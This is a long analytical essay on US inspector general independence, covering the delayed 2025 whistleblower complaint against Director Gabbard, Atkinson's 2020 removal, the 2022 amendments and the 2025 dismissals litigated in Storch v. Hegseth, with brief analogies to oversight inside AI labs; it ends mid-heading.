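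These facts show that the inquiry was thin, but not that Atkinson broke the rules. Section 3033 gave him two weeks to decide whether the complaint *appeared* credible. It did not require him to establish what happened, and he testified that he had not tried to. Nor does it require complainants to have firsthand knowledge. The record of the call was at the White House, where he had no direct right to records. He could still have asked for it, and a refusal would have been worth reporting to the committees.

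The release also accuses Atkinson of ignoring the Justice Department and the acting Director when he wrote to the House committee on 9 September. But the Director's own general counsel told the committees in a 2019 letter that Atkinson had informed them of the complaint "after consulting with the ODNI". The Office of Legal Counsel had concluded only that the Director did not have to forward the complaint, not that the inspector general could not mention it.

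The release quotes Atkinson's testimony that he never considered the complainant to be politically biased. That is hard to reconcile with his warning to Maguire in August 2019, but the warning also shows that he did not hide the issue from the official who had to decide what to do next. The record of the call confirmed the allegation's central point. *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) recounts that Trump had asked Zelensky for a "favor", which was to announce an investigation of Democrats including Biden. The Justice Department found no violation of campaign finance law, but that finding does not bear on whether Trump made the request.

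### The complaint about the Director

Gabbard was already the subject of an urgent concern complaint when she published the transcripts. An intelligence employee had alleged that, for political purposes, someone restricted the distribution of a highly classified report and an intelligence agency's lawyers failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

The report concerned a call the National Security Agency had intercepted, in which two foreign nationals discussed a person close to Trump. The complainant's lawyer said Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the agency to send the details only to her, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. An intelligence official told CBS News that analysts could not tell whether the call was gossip or deliberate misinformation. Gabbard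 denied wrongdoing.

The fullest chronology is in *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from Whistleblower Aid, whose lawyers represent the employee who complained. In mid-April 2025 the employee gave the inspector general's office a one-page complaint that deliberately left out compartmented information. Investigators asked for the underlying evidence, and the employee completed the submission on 21 May.

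On 4 June, 14 days later, the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, ruled that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not determine whether they were credible. The office told the complainant of the ruling on 6 June, and the complainant replied the same day that they intended to go to the committees in person.

At that point the next step depended on Gabbard. Employees whose complaints the inspector general does not find credible may contact the committees themselves, but they must first send the Director a statement of the complaint, through the inspector general, and get directions on how to contact the committees "in accordance with appropriate security practices". The inspector general's acting counsel asked Gabbard's acting general counsel for those directions on 6 June and at least once a month after that, but received none.

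Section 3033 gives the inspector general 14 days and the Director seven, but sets no deadline for the Director to give security directions. Gabbard's general counsel, Jack Dever, later pointed this out to the complainant's lawyers. They conceded that he might be "technically correct" but answered that no reasonable person would think the Director could take as long as she liked. They were surely right about what Congress intended, since the directions are supposed to settle only how the employee contacts the committees. But the law doesn't penalize delay or let anyone else give the directions if the Director doesn't. An AI lab could easily make the same mistake. If its staff needed approval from the security department before taking secret material to the board, and that department answered to the chief executive, a complaint about the chief executive could wait indefinitely.

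Security was a real difficulty. Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October 2025, wrote to the committees that the intelligence report was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern complaint. The agency that produced it would normally have described it only orally, and only to the "Gang of Eight", the Democratic and Republican leaders of each chamber and of each intelligence committee. But if there was already a recognised way to tell those eight people, it should not have taken until the next year to work out how to use it.

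### Whether the seven-day duty applied anyway

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, argued that the complaint should have reached Congress within 21 days, according to TribLive's *Republicans reject complaint about Tulsi Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*. He evidently added the inspector general's 14 days to the Director's seven. That deadline holds only if the Director must forward every complaint, including those the inspector general does not find credible. Salon (2026) and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard's hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* describe a narrower duty to forward only complaints that the inspector general finds credible.

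The wording slightly favours Warner. The inspector general must determine "whether" a complaint appears credible and, "upon making such a determination", must send it to the Director with the finding. A decision that a complaint is not credible is also such a determination. The Director must then forward whatever the inspector general has sent, with no exception for complaints found not credible.

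The best argument for the narrower reading is the next clause, which lets employees go to the committees themselves if the inspector general does not find their complaint credible. They would hardly need that right if the Director were already sending the complaint. But they might still want it, because the committees would receive the complaint with an unfavourable finding, and perhaps the Director's comments, which the employees would have had no chance to answer.

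In practice, the inspector general's office treated the complainant's request for directions as the way to proceed in 2025. In a letter to Gabbard dated 24 February 2026, Senator Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, similarly relied on her duty to provide directions and did not mention the seven days (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

Section 3033 requires the inspector general to decide whether a complaint appears credible and does not provide for an answer of "cannot tell". Johnson's ruling of 4 June may therefore not have been a determination, in which case it could not start the Director's seven-day deadline. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, she found that the claim about restricting the report did not appear credible, though she still could not assess the claim about the lawyers. On Warner's reading, she should have sent that finding to Gabbard with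 the complaint. But the seven days run from the Director's receipt, and the lawyers' chronology lists no such delivery in June.

The complainant's lawyers also wrote that nobody told their client about the new finding until February 2026. If so, the inspector general's office missed its own three-day deadline by almost eight months.

### How long the delay was

Klepper reported a delay of eight months, while Warner and Himes wrote that the complainant had filed "over nine months earlier in May 2025". The figures differ because their starting dates differ. By all accounts, congressional leaders began to see the complaint in the first days of February 2026. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) gives the date as Tuesday 3 February, but the inspector general's office confirmed to the Associated Press (Newsday, 2026) that some lawmakers and staff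 had read copies on Monday 2 February.

| Counting from | Time until 2 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025, when the complainant filed the one-page version | About nine and a half months |
| 21 May 2025, when the complainant completed the submission | Eight months and 12 days |
| 6 June 2025, when the complainant asked for directions | Just under eight months |
| 4 December 2025, when Gabbard promised to provide directions | 60 days |

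"Over nine months" is correct for the one-page version but not for a complaint filed in May. It is fairest to measure the Director's part in the delay from 6 June, because nobody had asked her office for anything before then.

### Gabbard's account

Newsday reports that Gabbard wrote in a social media post on 7 February 2026 that she had known of the complaint in June 2025 and believed the matter had ended when the inspector general found it not credible. She said she learned only in December that she still had to do something, and then "took immediate action". She also pointed out that Johnson had become acting inspector general under President Biden, so the finding in her favour had not come from an ally.

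Fox's letter of 2 February supports part of this. According to extracts in the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'* (2026), he raised the subject when he met Gabbard and Dever on 4 December, and Gabbard told him that her previous acting general counsel had never mentioned the request. She promised directions "as soon as practicable". Fox blamed the wider delay on the complexity of the classified material, the government shutdown that began in October, and the change of inspector general.

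Fox agreed with Johnson about the allegation against Gabbard. He wrote that the complainant could not have known why the report had a limited distribution, and that there were many legitimate reasons for limiting it. He would probably not have called the complaint an urgent concern, but he respected his predecessor's decision. Under the 2022 amendment, he alone would have decided whether it was an urgent concern, so if the complaint had arrived six months later, it might never have reached Congress. Fox had been a senior adviser to Gabbard before his appointment, according to his ODNI biography. That makes his judgement harder for outsiders to accept, though it does not make him wrong, especially as Johnson had reached the same view of the allegation.

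Gabbard may well not have known about the request before December, but her office did, and the law places the duty on the Director. The shutdown lasted 43 days and began almost four months after the request. Her claim of immediate action is harder to accept, because she gave her final approval on 30 January, eight weeks after meeting Fox. By her own account, she first saw the complaint only about two weeks before her post. She gave the approval three days before the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint's existence, so the story's publication cannot have caused it, though Warner said that the Gang of Eight had been negotiating for six months.

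### What reached Congress

Fox's staff hand-delivered the complaint to members of the Gang of Eight. The members could read a heavily redacted copy but had to return it and could not take notes. The Republican chairs of both committees concluded that the complaint was not credible. Warner said it had too many redactions for him to judge.

The complainant had instead asked to speak to the committees. On 3 February Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026) objected that Gabbard had given directions to the inspector general but not to the complainant. Dever replied that the complainant could tell Congress that the complaint existed but not what was in it, and warned that a briefing might lead to criminal charges. In describing what the complainant could disclose, Dever conflated two separate rights in section 3033. Any complainant may reveal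 that a complaint exists. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the complainant may also submit its contents after receiving directions.

The lawyers threatened to sue. They would have had to overcome the ban on judicial review, perhaps by arguing that the ban covers only "an action taken by the Director" and that Gabbard had not taken any action.

By 24 February the complainant still had no directions, according to Warner and Himes. Members of the Gang of Eight had meanwhile asked to see the intelligence report, and Gabbard's office had refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain communications confidential. Warner and Himes called this unprecedented for an intelligence report and asked whether the president himself had invoked the privilege. Gabbard announced her resignation on 22 May (Common Dreams, *'Good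 Riddance': Tulsi Gabbard Resigns as Trump's Director of National Intelligence*, 2026). Bill Pulte became acting Director on 19 June (Reed, *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications*, 2026). The duty to give directions belongs to the post, so whatever part Gabbard left undone passed to Pulte, and it still had no deadline.

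## What did the 2020 removal show, and what did Congress change afterwards?

Only the president can remove the intelligence community inspector general. President Donald Trump used that power on 3 April 2020 to dismiss Michael Atkinson, who had told Congress that the Ukraine complaint existed. Two months earlier, the Senate had acquitted Trump of the charges that grew out of that complaint.

### The letter and the leave

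On a Friday night in 2020, Trump told the intelligence committees by letter that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the Intelligence Community Inspector General. Trump wrote that it was "vital" to have "the fullest confidence" in inspectors general and that this was "no longer the case" with Atkinson, according to Axios' *Trump ousting intelligence community inspector general* (2020). He gave no example of anything Atkinson had done wrong. The removal would take effect "30 days from today", according to NPR's *President Trump fires Intelligence Community Inspector General Michael Atkinson* (2020).

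Trump immediately put Atkinson on paid leave for those 30 days and chose Thomas Monheim as acting inspector general. Monheim had been general counsel of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, deputy general counsel in the Director's office and an associate counsel to the president. The White House's summary of his career lists no job in an inspector general's office.

At a coronavirus briefing the next day, a reporter asked Trump whether Atkinson had simply been doing his job. According to the White House transcript, Trump answered that Atkinson did "a terrible job", took a "fake report" to Congress and was "not a big Trump fan". He complained that Atkinson had never come to see him and had claimed to be in a hurry when "there was no rush". He also said he had the "absolute right" to make the decision.

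Trump's charge that Atkinson acted hastily is weak, since Atkinson had only 14 days to decide whether the whistleblower's complaint appeared credible. Trump's objection that Atkinson had not looked at the record of the call was stronger. But the remarks mattered mainly because they tied the removal to the Ukraine complaint, which the letter had not mentioned.

Atkinson drew the same connection in a statement on 5 April, writing that it was hard not to think he had lost the president's confidence for "having faithfully discharged my legal obligations" (CNN, 2020). He added that he understood presidents could remove inspectors general "for cause", according to Good Morning America's *Inspector general fired by Trump urges whistleblowers to keep speaking out*, though the law did not require any cause.

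The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reports that Michael Horowitz, who chaired the council of inspectors general, praised Atkinson's integrity and professionalism. In a letter on 8 April, five Democratic and three Republican senators asked Trump for a detailed explanation within five days. They also objected that the immediate leave had "effectively removed" Atkinson before the notice period ended (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Following ICIG Removal, Peters Joins Bipartisan Call to Safeguard Inspector General Independence*, 2020).

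Other inspectors general lost their posts that spring. Within days Trump displaced Glenn Fine, the acting inspector general of the Defense Department, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Protecting the Independence of the Federal Inspector General Offices* (2020). On 15 May he gave notice that he would remove Steve Linick at the State Department and named a new acting inspector general at the Transportation Department.

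### A notice rule with two gaps

The requirement for 30 days' notice predates Atkinson's removal. The 2020 edition of the U.S. Code required the president to send the intelligence committees "the reasons for the removal" in writing at least 30 days before it took effect. The Code's amendment notes list no change to that clause between 2010, when Congress created the post, and December 2022.

The clause did not define "reasons", so a president could give one that explained nothing. It also did not prohibit other lawful personnel actions short of removal or transfer, such as paid leave. An inspector general could therefore lose access to the office and its staff on the first day of the notice period, while Congress was supposed to be discussing whether the removal was justified.

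President Barack Obama had used both gaps in 2009 when he removed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs volunteer programmes. According to the lawsuit Walpin later brought, a White House lawyer telephoned him on 10 June and gave him an hour to resign or lose his post. The White House cut off his access to his office, staff and email the same day. Obama wrote to Congress on 11 June, and Trump's 2020 letter repeated the key sentences of Obama's letter almost word for word.

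Walpin sued to get his post back and lost. Judge Henderson (2011) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Walpin v. Corporation for National and Community Services* that paid leave was not removal, because Walpin stayed on the payroll until 18 July, more than 30 days after the letters. The court also held that the notice rule gave him "no right to continued duty performance", and that Obama's loss of confidence was a sufficient reason under the law's "minimal statutory mandate".

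Walpin had asked for an order compelling officials to reinstate him, and courts grant such orders only to someone with a "clear and indisputable" right. The judges therefore had to decide only whether the law clearly forbade immediate leave, not whether allowing it was a fair reading. Henderson also pointed out that Congress had meant the 30 days to allow a fuller discussion, which had taken place. Five days after Obama's letter, the White House told senators that Walpin had seemed confused and disoriented at a board meeting.

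The case concerned the Inspector General Act of 1978, whose removal clause was nearly identical to the one in section 3033, so any lawyer advising Trump in 2020 could have concluded that Obama's method was legally safe. An AI lab would leave the same gap if its charter protected the overseer only from dismissal, because the chief executive could still suspend the overseer's accounts and building pass in minutes.

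### How the Senate got an explanation

The White House (2020) replied on 26 May, after the senators' deadline and more than three weeks after Atkinson's removal took effect. The president's counsel, Pat Cipollone, cited the Walpin case to defend the wording and the leave, and praised Monheim's qualifications. He still did not explain why Trump had lost confidence in Atkinson.

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Finance Committee and a longtime supporter of inspectors general, wanted to know why Trump had removed Atkinson, though he had never disputed the president's power to do so. On 4 June he blocked two of Trump's nominees, one for a senior State Department post and the other for director of the National Counterterrorism Center. Eight days later Cipollone sent him a transcript of the April press briefing and said the remarks in it were the official explanation.

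Grassley (2020), in *Statement of Senator Charles E. Grassley*, accepted that this met the legal requirement and released the nominees, but he did not think the reasons justified the removal. He inferred that Trump objected to how quickly Atkinson had acted, or to Atkinson's part in the impeachment generally. Grassley said he understood the president's irritation, but answered that requiring a full investigation before a complaint went to Congress could delay important information and discourage whistleblowers.

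Grassley's pressure had worked, but he obtained only remarks that had been televised ten weeks earlier. When he received them, Atkinson had been out of the post for 40 days. Grassley blamed administrations of both parties for misreading the law and introduced a bipartisan bill to clarify it.

### What changed in December 2022

Congress closed most of the gaps through the annual defence policy law, Public Law 117-263, which took effect on 23 December 2022. Section 5202 covers removal and leave, and section 5203 covers acting inspectors general.

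The notice period is still 30 days, but the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* now requires the president to give the committees a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". The president must also name any body that has investigated, or is still investigating, the inspector general over a matter related to the removal. If the inquiry has finished, the president must include its findings, which makes it harder to hint at misconduct that an investigation has already ruled out.

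The law now calls leave of this kind "nonduty status". Only the president can impose it on the intelligence community inspector general, and the president must normally send the committees detailed reasons at least 15 days before it begins. During the 30 days before a removal, the president can impose it only after determining that the inspector general's presence in the workplace poses one of four kinds of threat.

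The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Inspector General Independence and Empowerment Act* (2022), a report on the bill behind these changes, lists four threats that allow an inspector general's leave to begin on the day the president explains it to Congress. The inspector general might endanger people, destroy evidence relevant to an investigation, endanger government property, or "otherwise jeopardize legitimate government interests". The first three are sensible grounds, but the fourth could cover almost anything, and nobody else has to agree with the president's judgement.

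The law also limits who can serve as acting inspector general. In 2020 Trump used the general law on vacancies, which did not require experience in an inspector general's office. Two of the acting inspectors general he chose were already helping to run the departments they would oversee. Stephen Akard ran an office in the State Department, and Howard Elliott headed the Transportation Department's agency for pipelines and hazardous materials.

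An acting inspector general must now be a senior official from an inspector general's office. While an inspector general is on leave, the replacement must come from that inspector general's own office. These rules would have excluded Akard and Elliott, but also Monheim, whom President Joe Biden later nominated for the permanent post and the Senate confirmed in 2021. They are blunt, but they stop a president from handing an unfinished inquiry to an official from the department under investigation.

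A president can also weaken an office by leaving it without a permanent head. By June 2021, the CIA and the Defense Department had each lacked a confirmed inspector general for more than five years, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *IG Independence and Empowerment Act* (2021). Congress now requires the president to explain any inspector general vacancy that lasts more than 210 days without a nomination.

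### April 2020 under the new rules

The table sets the events of 2020 beside what the present law would have required.

| Date in 2020 | What happened | Under the 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 3 April | Trump cites lost confidence, puts Atkinson on leave and turns to Monheim | Trump must give detailed reasons and disclose any related inquiry; Atkinson keeps working |
| Saturday 4 April | Trump tells reporters what he thinks of Atkinson | Trump can say the same, but the committees already have his reasons in writing |
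| Wednesday 8 April | Eight senators ask for reasons | Senators can question the reasons they have, with Atkinson still in his office |
| Sunday 3 May | The removal takes effect | The removal can take effect; a senior official from an inspector general's office takes over |
| Friday 12 June | Cipollone supplies the official explanation | Congress has had an explanation for ten weeks |

Atkinson would still have lost his job on 3 May. The president has to give specific reasons, but they don't have to be good, and an accusation that Atkinson had rushed a false complaint to Congress would probably have been specific enough. But he could have answered it while he still had his files and staff. He could also have told the committees which inquiries were unfinished and handed those inquiries over properly. The committees would have had a month to argue with the president before the removal, but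 they could not have stopped it.

Trump's 2020 letter would not comply with the current law, which requires a detailed explanation. The judges in Walpin's case accepted an unexplained loss of confidence as a reason for removal because the law did not then require detail. However, section 3033 sets no penalty for a vague letter and has no explicit provision that keeps an inspector general in office if the president sends one.

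Under the amended law, Trump could still have shortened Atkinson's last month at work. For example, he could have put Atkinson on leave on 3 April if he had declared that Atkinson's presence jeopardised "legitimate government interests" and explained the threat to the committees.

The other way is to start the leave more than 30 days before the removal. Trump could have given 15 days' notice of leave on 3 April, started the leave on 18 April, and set the removal for 19 May. The law forbids placing an inspector general on leave during the 30 days before removal, and 18 April is 31 days before 19 May. If the ban applies only to the date the leave starts, Atkinson would have lost access to his office after 15 days instead of 30. The wording seems to allow this, though a court might treat it as an obvious evasion.

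Under either method, someone from Atkinson's own office, rather than Monheim, would have taken over during the leave. This is perhaps the most useful difference, because even if the president had sidelined Atkinson on the first day, people who already knew his cases would have kept control of them for the next month.

Biden was the first president to use the new rules. In spring 2024 he notified Congress that he intended to remove the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, and he replaced the acting inspector general of the Commerce Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024).

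### The protection that Congress rejected

A president who follows all these rules can still remove an inspector general for doing the job well. For-cause protection would have prevented that, at least in law, by allowing removal only for stated kinds of misconduct or neglect.

The House had already passed a bill with a similar clause, by 404 votes to 11, in the 2007–2008 Congress. Representative Jim Cooper, a Democrat, sponsored the clause, according to POGO's *Lessons Learned from Obama's Removal of CNCS Inspector General*, but Congress left it out of the Inspector General Reform Act of 2008. That omission weakens the argument eight senators made in their April 2020 protest, that Congress had intended presidents to remove inspectors general only on clear evidence of wrongdoing or failure to do the job.

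The House tried again in June 2021, when it passed a bill by 221 votes to 182. The version that came out of committee allowed a president to remove an inspector general only for one of nine documented reasons:

- being permanently unable to do the job
- neglect of duty
- malfeasance, meaning wrongdoing in office
- a felony conviction or seriously immoral conduct
- knowingly breaking a law or regulation
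- managing the office very badly
- wasting public money on a serious scale
- abusing the powers of the post
- inefficiency

That November a Senate committee replaced the House text with a compromise from its Democratic chair, Gary Peters, and its senior Republican, Rob Portman. They dropped for-cause protection and shortened the House's 30-day notice period for placing an inspector general on leave to 15 days.

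Supporters of for-cause protection worried most about inspectors general who were still in office. Liz Hempowicz of POGO told the House committee that after the removals of 2020, people in the inspector general community feared that following the facts would end their careers. A notice rule does little for them, because a president can still dismiss them after explaining why. Nine former inspectors general also urged Congress to adopt for-cause protection. In response to the objection that it would make bad officials "untouchable", they said a president could still remove anyone who was ineffective or unwilling to do rigorous work.

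The main objection is constitutional. Article II gives executive power to the president, who is responsible for what executive officials do. Cipollone argued in his letter of May 2020 that the president must be able to remove officials in whom he has lost confidence, because otherwise he would answer for people he could not control. Cipollone relied on Supreme Court decisions from 1926 and 2010 that describe removal as part of the president's supervision of executive officials.

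Presidents of both parties had objected even to the much lighter duty of giving notice. In 1977, under President Jimmy Carter, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called a similar reporting rule an "improper restriction" on the power to remove. When President George H. W. Bush signed the law that created the CIA's statutory inspector general in 1989, he said he would give Congress his reasons for any removal "as a matter of comity rather than statutory obligation". A lawyer who thinks a president need not even explain a removal is unlikely to accept a rule that forbids the removal.

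The Congressional Research Service took the opposite view in April 2021, concluding that for-cause limits "appear to be a constitutionally permissible means of encouraging independence for most IGs". The House committee quoted this in support of its bill. Inspectors general investigate and recommend but do not run programmes, so a president who cannot freely remove one still controls what the agency does. Federal law already lets the Postal Service's governors remove its inspector general only for cause, and only if at least seven of them agree in writing.

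For-cause protection would not have guaranteed that Atkinson kept his job. Trump might have called his failure to ask for the record of the call "neglect of duty", or called something else "inefficiency". But Trump would have had to document the charge, and Atkinson could have asked a court to decide whether it was true. In Walpin's case, the judges had no reason to examine whether the president's complaint was fair, because the law allowed the president to remove him either way.

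However, the clause as the House committee drafted it would not have covered Atkinson's post. The committee cited his removal as its first example of why inspectors general needed protection, but the clause would have amended only the Inspector General Act of 1978, and he served under section 3033. The weaker rules that Congress passed apply to his successors because sections 5202 and 5203 amended both laws.

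## Did the removal rules hold in 2025 and 2026?

The 2022 rules on removal failed their first serious test. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in the first week of his second term without giving Congress the notice or detailed reasons the law required. A judge found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate anyone. The rules on who may fill a vacancy have held up better.

### The dismissals of 24 January 2025

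Two officials in the White House personnel office sent the dismissals by email on a Friday evening. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Waxman, Ogden, Volchok and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the email to Phyllis Fong, the Agriculture Department's inspector general since 2002, stating that "due to changing priorities" her position was "terminated, effective immediately".

Fong concluded that her dismissal by the White House was unlawful and therefore had no effect, so she went to work on Monday. She held several meetings before employees of the department she oversaw cut off her computer access, took her phone and deactivated her badge.

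The day after the emails, Trump told reporters that he did not know the people he had dismissed but that "some people thought that some were unfair". He called the removals "a very standard thing to do". Waxman and colleagues, who represented eight of the dismissed officials, reply that every new president since 1989, including Trump in 2017, had kept the inspectors general he inherited. Even a president who gave notice on inauguration day, 20 January, could not have lawfully removed anyone before 19 February.

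Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, had the largest intelligence remit of those dismissed. He had been the National Security Agency's inspector general until 2022. Trump also dismissed Cardell Richardson, who covered the State Department's intelligence bureau, but kept the inspectors general at the Justice and Homeland Security departments (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Waxman and colleagues count only two cabinet-level inspectors general who kept their jobs, so the Energy Department's inspector general, who covers its intelligence office, must have been dismissed too.

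Totals vary with the date and the method of counting. Lawfare counts 19 by adding the inspector general of the U.S. Agency for International Development, whom Trump dismissed on 11 February, and the Treasury post, even though it was already vacant and a career deputy was running the office. Later counts exceed 20.

The post of intelligence community inspector general had no permanent holder for Trump to remove in January 2025, so the notice rule in section 3033 remains untested. But the rule he ignored when he removed other inspectors general, in the Inspector General Act of 1978, has nearly the same wording.

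### Storch v. Hegseth

Storch, Richardson, Fong and five others sued on 12 February 2025. They asked Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, to declare that they still held their posts, to stop their agencies from keeping them out, and to award back pay.

In her 24 September ruling, Reyes wrote of the Inspector General Act, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious," according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. The 2022 amendments worked in that they made the breach easy to identify. Gerald Walpin had lost his case in 2011 partly because the old law did not clearly forbid what President Obama had done to him.

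Reyes still refused to reinstate the inspectors general. A court will normally order the government to reinstate someone only if the person would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later make up for. Reyes reasoned that the plaintiffs had lost at most 30 days of service, since Trump could send Congress proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) quotes her calling the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach".

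Her reasoning follows from the rule's design, since the law gives an inspector general no right to keep the job and so leaves a judge little to restore. But her reasoning addresses only what the inspectors general lost. The notice period is mainly meant to let Congress question a removal before it happens, and Congress was not a plaintiff, although several senators filed a brief in support. By the time of the ruling, the administration had nominated replacements for five of the eight posts, and the Senate had confirmed one of them.

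Congress could also press the president to explain the removals, but it did so less than in 2020. That year, Chuck Grassley blocked two nominees to get an explanation for Michael Atkinson's removal. On 28 January 2025, he and the Democratic senator Richard Durbin wrote to Trump to ask for the missing reasons. Almost eight months later, Reyes noted that they had received no reply.

The judge left open whether the plaintiffs should get back pay, and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over another official's removal. According to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*, she described the precedents limiting a president's removal power as "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice".

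The case resumed after the Supreme Court ruled. On 20 July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision on the law without a trial. They had until 3 August to request a preliminary conference, which she wanted to hold in the week of 24 August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth*, last updated on 22 July, contains no ruling on back pay or on whether the notice rule is constitutional.

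If the plaintiffs were entitled only to pay for the notice period, they might each receive about a month's salary. If their removals had no legal effect, as they argue, they could be owed salary for a much longer period. The smaller sum would hardly deter a president, because he would not be paying it himself.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Slaughter

Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. He did so even though the statute let a president remove commissioners only for cause, a limit the Supreme Court had upheld in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

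On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled the 1935 decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the reasoning. The majority read Article II much as Trump's counsel had in 2020, and held that the president must be able to remove at will the officials who use executive power. The Court treated the commission's powers to make binding regulations, judge cases and sue companies as executive.

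Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founders and early judges disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the majority's reasoning should not apply to the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their for-cause protection in another decision the same day. The majority answered that the central bank has a "distinct historical tradition".

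*Slaughter* makes for-cause protection for inspectors general much harder to defend, although the case did not concern them. In 2021, the Congressional Research Service thought such protection was constitutional for most inspectors general. Before *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court recognised two exceptions to removal at will, one for certain expert commissions and one for "inferior officers" with limited duties and no power over policy or administration. Inferior officers have some executive authority but work under a more senior official. In *Slaughter*, the Court eliminated or nearly eliminated the first exception. It did not directly address the second, so a bill like the one the House passed in 2021 would have to rely on that exception.

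### The case for presidential control

The best statement of the argument against the notice rule is *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (Soskin, 2025), which supported the government against his former colleagues. Soskin was the Transportation Department's inspector general and lost his job the same night as the plaintiffs.

He argues that if the president cannot remove an inspector general, no elected official is responsible for what the inspector general does. Voters choose a president to oversee how the government carries out the law and can vote that president out, but they cannot vote out an inspector general.

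That matters because many inspectors general do more than write reports. Under the 1978 Act they can subpoena private companies, often without consulting a prosecutor. Some command dozens or hundreds of armed agents who can search homes and make arrests. The inspector general for health made 2,754 referrals to prosecutors in fiscal year 2024. Soskin argues that people with such powers over private citizens need someone above them, and that under the Constitution that person is the president.

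He also argues that presidential control protects inspectors general from the agencies they oversee. An inspector general can refuse a cabinet secretary's demands because the secretary is not really the boss. The plaintiffs had argued that they were employees under their agency heads' supervision, which would make it easier for Congress to protect their jobs. Soskin thinks that winning on this ground would deprive future inspectors general of the standing to refuse such demands.

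Soskin considers the notice rule a greater intrusion than the for-cause limits that the Supreme Court had already struck down. He argues that a for-cause rule lets a president dismiss someone immediately for misconduct, while the notice rule makes a president wait 30 days even with an excellent reason and normally keeps the official at work during that time. He also considers it unconstitutional to make a president document a threat before suspending an inspector general.

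Much of this is persuasive when an inspector general's target is an agency head, but it doesn't help when the target is the president, as in the Ukraine complaint of 2019. For such cases, Soskin relies on the tradition that presidents, out of respect for the office, let inspectors general stay from one administration to the next. He warns that inspectors general who seem to favour one party put that respect at risk. The dismissals showed that the tradition gives little protection, since they removed appointees of presidents from both parties.

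### Whether notice rules can survive

A notice rule limits when a president can remove someone, but the president still chooses whom to remove and why. Reyes described the president's authority to remove inspectors general as "undisputed". On this view, the rule is a duty to inform Congress, and *Slaughter* has little bearing on it.

Even before *Slaughter*, Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, thought the notice requirement was probably unconstitutional. In *Trump Fired 17 Inspectors General*, published three days after the dismissals, Goldsmith (2025) concluded that they were therefore probably lawful. He thought Congress had a stronger legal basis for restricting who could replace the people dismissed.

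Courts may treat parts of the rule differently, and the 30-day wait and the demand for detailed reasons are the most exposed to challenge. Soskin's brief acknowledges that a 2019 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, accepted a bare requirement to tell Congress the reasons for removing an inspector general. The office assumed that the requirement set no time limit and that any reasons, or none, would satisfy it.

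Since *Slaughter*, one judge has rejected a broad reading of the president's removal power. In July 2025 Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York for almost ten years, received an email dismissing her under Article II. Civil service law allowed her removal only for a reason connected with the quality of the service, and only after notice and a chance to respond (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). Judge Jesse Furman ruled in her favour on 26 October 2026. He warned that the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (quoted in Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In early December another judge let an immigration judge challenge a similar dismissal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration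 judge*).

These rulings help inspectors general only a little. The Attorney General appoints federal prosecutors, but the president appoints the most important inspectors general, and only the president can remove them. Limiting their removal therefore restricts the president more directly.

| Official | Limit on removal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission member | Cause | Unconstitutional under *Slaughter* |
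| Member of a similar commission | Usually cause | Probably unconstitutional, but *Slaughter* did not decide it |
| Federal Reserve governor | Cause | Constitutional, by a separate decision on the same day |
| Federal prosecutor below the top rank | Cause, notice and a chance to respond | Constitutional according to Furman |
| Inspector general appointed by the president | Notice and detailed reasons | Unsettled; Reyes assumed without deciding that the rule was valid |

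The intelligence community inspector general might have a better claim to be an inferior officer than Soskin did, because the Director supervises the office and can stop its inquiries. Most of its work also concerns the government rather than private citizens. But the Director's powers over the office, which would help it win protection from removal by the president, also leave it exposed to the Director. If Congress strengthened those powers to make this protection constitutional, the office would become less useful in the many cases that involve only the Director's agencies.

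### Who took over

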